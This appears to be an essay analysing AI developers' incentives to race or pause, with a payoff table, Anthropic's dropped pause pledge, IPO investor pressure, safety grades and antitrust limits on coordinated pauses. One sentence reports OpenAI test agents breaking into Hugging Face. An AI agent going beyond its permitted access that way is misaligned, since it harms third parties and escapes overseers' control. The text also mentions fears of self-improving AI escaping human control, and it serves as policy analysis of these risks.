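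Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model like the one in the release example. Six months of safety work would cut a model's chance of causing $1,000bn of harm from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If both release now, each earns $20bn. A developer that waits alone loses $10bn of business to the other. If both wait, each loses only $2bn, because customers have no other developer to switch to. The table leaves out liability.

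| | A's profit | B's profit | Expected harm if each model carries its own risk | Expected harm if the least careful release sets the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release now | $20bn | $20bn | $40bn | $20bn |
| A waits, B releases | $10bn | $30bn | $25bn | $20bn |
| A releases, B waits | $30bn | $10bn | $25bn | $20bn |
| Both wait | $18bn | $18bn | $10bn | $5bn |

A and B each earn more by releasing now, whatever the other does. If each model carries its own risk, A can still avoid $15bn of harm by waiting alone, and a board that gave the public's losses full weight would wait. If the risk depends only on the least careful release, A gives up $10bn by waiting alone and protects nobody, so even a board that cared only about humanity would have no reason to wait.

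One company's caution reduces some dangers more than others. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, more careful testing at OpenAI would have helped, whatever its rivals were doing. But a criminal who wants help with a pathogen will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards. Waiting alone can also increase the total risk. If A waits and B uses its extra customers and money to move faster, the total risk is higher than if A had released too, provided B's own chance of an accident rises by more than 1.5 percentage points.

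Fear of a disaster may not slow the AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which companies press on however large the catastrophe would be, because a company has little reason to hold back if a disaster caused by a rival would hurt it just as badly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally. Both results are less bleak if a company's own care makes a disaster less likely.

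### What a careful leader can change

The table treats B's choice as fixed, but B may copy A. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and it is the best argument for holding back alone. Suppose the least careful release determines the risk, and A's board counts a dollar of harm to the public the same as a dollar of A's profit. The board should then wait if there is at least a 43 percent chance that its waiting will lead B to wait too.

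Anthropic (2026) offers some evidence that rivals follow. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's against bioweapons, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have safety frameworks. The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but writing a policy costs much less than giving up $10bn, and the British government was also pressing developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

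A reputation for care can also attract staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company has since lost some of that community's goodwill. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026 and joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

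Anthropic also hoped that its tests would persuade governments to act once a model reached a dangerous level. By its own account, this mostly failed. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

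A company can set an example only while others are watching it, so it has a reason to stay near the front. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi lists, objects to Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". That may be true, but any developer could use it to justify going faster.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

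Anthropic said it narrowed its safety pledge because of ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (company statement in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

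The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals that it describes as nonbinding, and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances.

Competition is a strong argument against pausing alone when the risk depends on the least careful developer. It is a much weaker argument when the risk is an accident in Anthropic's own laboratories, because a pause would help even if nobody else paused. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause for risks of that kind. The ambiguity of the tests is a separate problem, and it would also affect a law binding every developer, since a regulator would have to decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

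Critics suspect money played a part. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth around $4bn when it made the promise and $380bn when it withdrew it, the same month it raised $30bn. Tech Trenches concedes that these dates do not prove the valuation caused the change. Growth made a pause more expensive, but by 2026 Anthropic also had more reason to doubt that rivals or governments would join it.

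Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that one developer's security measures achieve much less if others do not adopt them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Unlike OpenAI, which must at least wait for a rival to act before using its exception, Anthropic gave up its promise in advance.

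Developers have still held back on their own for short periods. Amodei counts the delay of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, among the costly steps his company has taken. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Neither company lost its place among the leaders, so a pause of a few weeks or months seems feasible, but nobody has paused long enough for a rival to take the lead.

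### The "not a safe AI company" statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

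The signatories included campaigners for a pause and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, the economist who proposed letting shareholders vote for safety over profit, also signed. According to Constantin (2026) in *'Not a safe AI company'*, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that convinces itself "its own dominance is the greater good".

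Anthropic did not immediately comment when The National asked about the statement for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Ten days later, a spokesperson defended the company in general terms to Nolan, saying it had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and to make companies compete on safety.

Anthropic's own documents offer good support for the charge about self-improving AI. Its prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and by September Claude was reportedly making more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Amodei said on the day of the listing that his company could drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen 90, and was using the difference to build its models properly. But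 METR, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

None of this proves that Anthropic's warnings are insincere, because a company that feared a reckless rival would race, and so would one that only wanted the market. But the two should differ on regulation. In the table, a rule that makes both developers wait costs each of them $2bn, a fifth of what A loses by waiting alone. A company that races only because its rivals do should be keen on such a rule, so the charge about lobbying is more serious than the charge about racing.

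Anthropic's draft federal bill is the best test of this question so far. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino said that Anthropic wants Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard, and that the draft left out Amodei's ideas for slowing development because they were too new to put into legal language. But thezvi replied that the draft's standard was not very strong, and thought the draft showed that Anthropic would accept too weak a compromise, even allowing that nobody circulates their ideal bill. That reply is persuasive, although Anthropic has promised to revise the draft and can still ask for more.

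### How investors without votes apply pressure

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026. The sale raised $81.3bn, some of it for the founders, and a private placement at the same price raised another $26bn. Outside shareholders cannot choose the board, which the trust and the founders control. They can still influence the board because the company needs much more money than it has.

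Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900bn on computing over the long term, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. In June it had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Together with the money from the listing, this would cover roughly a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. Revenue was running at $81bn a year by the end of October, but the company made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter.

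These contracts make a long pause expensive. If Anthropic had to pay the $900bn on a hypothetical schedule of equal payments over ten years, it would owe $45bn during a six-month pause. Its existing models would still earn money, but the company would be paying for chips it had planned to use for new ones.

A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money. To raise $50bn, Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million shares at $83, or more than 830 million at $60. Investors who dislike a delay can therefore make the founders and staff give up more of the company by paying less per share.

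Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took part in the private placement, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Anthropic depends on Google and Microsoft for computing power and on Nvidia for chips, and Google also sells a rival model. A supplier with no vote can still offer worse terms in the next contract. Anthropic warned that its suppliers borrow to build data centres, so lenders who lost confidence in AI could reduce its computing capacity without dealing with the company.

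Employees who hold equity create pressure within a company to protect its share price. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232bn of equity, or about $44 million each on average, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If a $10bn delay lowered the company's $1,500bn value by the same amount, or about 0.7%, the average employee would lose about $290,000. That is a lot of money, but the shares fell by almost ten times that percentage on one Tuesday in November, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reported. Staff are more likely to revolt because a delay seems to give a rival the lead than because of the direct cost of waiting six months.

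OpenAI faces similar pressure, though it has not yet listed its shares. It raised $122bn in March 2026, but its computing commitments had already reached $1.4 trillion by December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. It hopes to go public in 2027, so it has a strong reason to avoid disappointing investors before then.

The listing has also given Anthropic some room to wait. Shareholders, unlike lenders, cannot demand their money back, and a company with over $200bn in hand can survive a bad year. But losing the vote weakens investors who want safety more than it weakens those who want profit. Someone who wants profit can pay less for the shares, which hurts the founders financially. Someone who wants more testing would usually file a proposal or vote against a director, and the founders can defeat both. New York City's comptroller,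 Mark Levine, complained that the founders' control "gives no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism", according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*.

### Safety grades and legal form

If legal form helped companies resist these pressures, public benefit corporations (PBCs) might have better safety records. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In December 2025, it published these grades for the main American developers.

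| Developer | Legal form at the time | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary listed corporation | C |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation, formerly a PBC | D |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation with a controlling founder | D |

The two PBCs took the top two places, but five companies are far too few to show that their legal form was the reason. If the order were random, they would still take those places one time in ten. Factors other than legal form also affected the order. Anthropic's founders chose an unusual structure because they already cared about safety, and they would probably have spent more on safety than Meta under any charter. OpenAI had been a PBC for only a few weeks, so its grade mostly reflects work it did under its old structure. Google DeepMind, which is part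 of an ordinary corporation, scored almost as well.

The grades also measure more than how safe a company's models are. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) covers how openly companies discuss extreme risks. Its notes on Anthropic list Amodei's warning to Congress about bioweapons and the signatures of four co-founders on a statement about extinction. Such warnings are useful to the public, but a company can issue them without making its models safer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement against Anthropic a year after these notes. His signature is consistent with the institute's grades, because the highest was only a C+.

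### Agreeing to wait together

Both developers in the table would harm their business much less by waiting together than by waiting alone. In September 2026, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in an essay, *We must pace the frontier*, and supported placing independent evaluators inside Anthropic and other laboratories. That month, OpenAI's representatives said they had talked to companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development, the Associated Press reported.

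A private agreement would be fragile, because once B has agreed to wait, A can earn $12bn more by breaking its word. Evaluators inside each company would make cheating harder to hide. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals who learn that they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners, which suggests that evaluators should be careful about what they pass on. They could confirm that a company had done its safety work without revealing how capable its AI was.

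American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to hold back products looks very much like one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to a six-month delay could face a government lawsuit, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

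Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of using a joint research programme to delay pollution-control equipment. AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor. They have more freedom to share safety research or develop common voluntary tests. Congress could also exempt a supervised pause from antitrust law, preferably one that a public body could end.

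Antitrust law generally also allows developers to lobby together for a law that binds them all. In the example, such a law would need a penalty of more than $12bn, or a power to stop the release, because a smaller fine would leave cheating profitable. Existing American laws have neither. A federal rule of this kind looks unlikely soon, because President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

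China is a serious problem even for people who worry about the risks of AI, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. If the closest Chinese developer were a year behind, American companies could all spend six months on safety and still be ahead. If it were only three months behind, the same delay would put it ahead, and the public would again depend on how careful the new leader was. In that case, American companies would need an agreement with China to delay for more than three months without losing the lead.
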